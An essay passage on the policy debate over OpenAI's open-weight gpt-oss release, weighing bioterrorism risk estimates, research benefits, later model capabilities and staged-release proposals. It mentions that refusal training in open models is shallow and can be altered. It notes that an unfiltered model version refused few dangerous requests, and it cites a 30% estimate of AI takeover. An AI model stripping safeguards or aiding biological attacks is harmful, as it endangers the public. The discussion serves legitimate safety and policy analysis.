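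Open weights also help researchers make AI safer. Casper and colleagues say that open weights allow more open research and testing, even though the models can spread irreversibly. Thinking Machines argues that researchers know how shallow refusal training is only because they could examine and alter open models. Companies and researchers can also build defences from these models, as OpenAI did when it turned gpt-oss into a tool for classifying harmful text. If only a few companies control strong models, everyone else is less able to understand or check them.

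Greenblatt took the possible harm more seriously than most supporters of the release did, but still thought the release was good on balance. He guessed that it would cause about 2,000 additional deaths through bioterrorism. This is an expected value, which weights each possible death toll by its probability. For example, a one in 10,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 20 million people gives the same figure. His guess could be much too high or much too low. He said it would be higher if every other developer were at least as careful as OpenAI, because gpt-oss would then add more risk.

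Greenblatt tentatively supported the release because he thought open models could help prevent something worse than the deaths it might cause. He is most worried that very advanced AI systems could escape human control, and he put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%. Open models let safety researchers outside the big companies do experiments that need access to a model's weights, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. Still, the possible deaths made him reluctant to endorse the release strongly.

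His conclusion depends heavily on that 30%. He wrote that accepting such harm probably wouldn't make sense if he expected governments and companies to handle the later risks well. Someone who thinks an AI takeover is very unlikely could accept his estimate of deaths and reach the opposite conclusion about the release.

It is also unclear how much the research benefit depended on publishing the larger model. When Greenblatt made the same argument earlier about open models in general, a commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest ones and mostly worked with much smaller ones. Greenblatt agreed that this was uncertain, but expected people to use bigger models as the software for studying them improved. If the commenter was right, OpenAI could have provided much of the research benefit by releasing only gpt-oss-20b, the smaller, less capable model.

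### The argument in late 2026

Newer open models have overtaken gpt-oss in biology, so it now adds very little to what an attacker can download. This limits how long gpt-oss could have made much difference, but it does not prove OpenAI was right in 2025, because any extra risk would have been greatest in the months before better models appeared.

The same argument would be much harder to make for a leading open model today. OpenAI could compare gpt-oss with a strong closed model that it had rated below High, but it now treats its leading models as High in biology. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives GPT-6.2 Astra a score of about 61% on VCT, compared with 21.6% for experts. The developer of an open model that came close to GPT-6.2 Astra could not make a similarly reassuring comparison. It could still argue that its model added little to other open models, but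 the ratchet weakens that part of the argument.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra with safeguards that would stop working if its weights were published. In one of SecureBio's tests, an early version without OpenAI's separate biological filters refused only about 2% of dangerous requests. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused them all, as the versions with full safeguards already had.

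Open models may catch up soon. Epoch AI found an average lag of about four months for 2026. If that lag applied to biology, an open model would match GPT-6.2 Astra in about March 2027.

Wallace and colleagues wrote that even small open models might reach High capability if progress continued, and that safe releases would then probably need new methods. They suggested finding ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks, and investing more in society's defences against biological and other threats. Greenblatt wanted companies that publish such models at least to remove virology from the training data and to campaign for better screening of DNA orders. The doubts about OpenAI's filters make it hard to know how much removing virology data would achieve.

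In July 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, opposed a ban on open-weight models but called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He feared that a capable model might let someone make a dangerous virus quickly, while defending against it would take years. Anthropic sells closed models and so has a commercial interest in the question, but the concern is reasonable. Developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than fixing a software flaw, which a company can often do within days.

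Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages. A developer would first offer monitored access, then let users fine-tune the model on the developer's own servers, and publish the weights only if the evidence supported it. OpenAI could have done this with gpt-oss and watched what people tried to train it to do. This would have delayed anyone who needed to run the model privately, and a determined attacker could have used another open model in the meantime.
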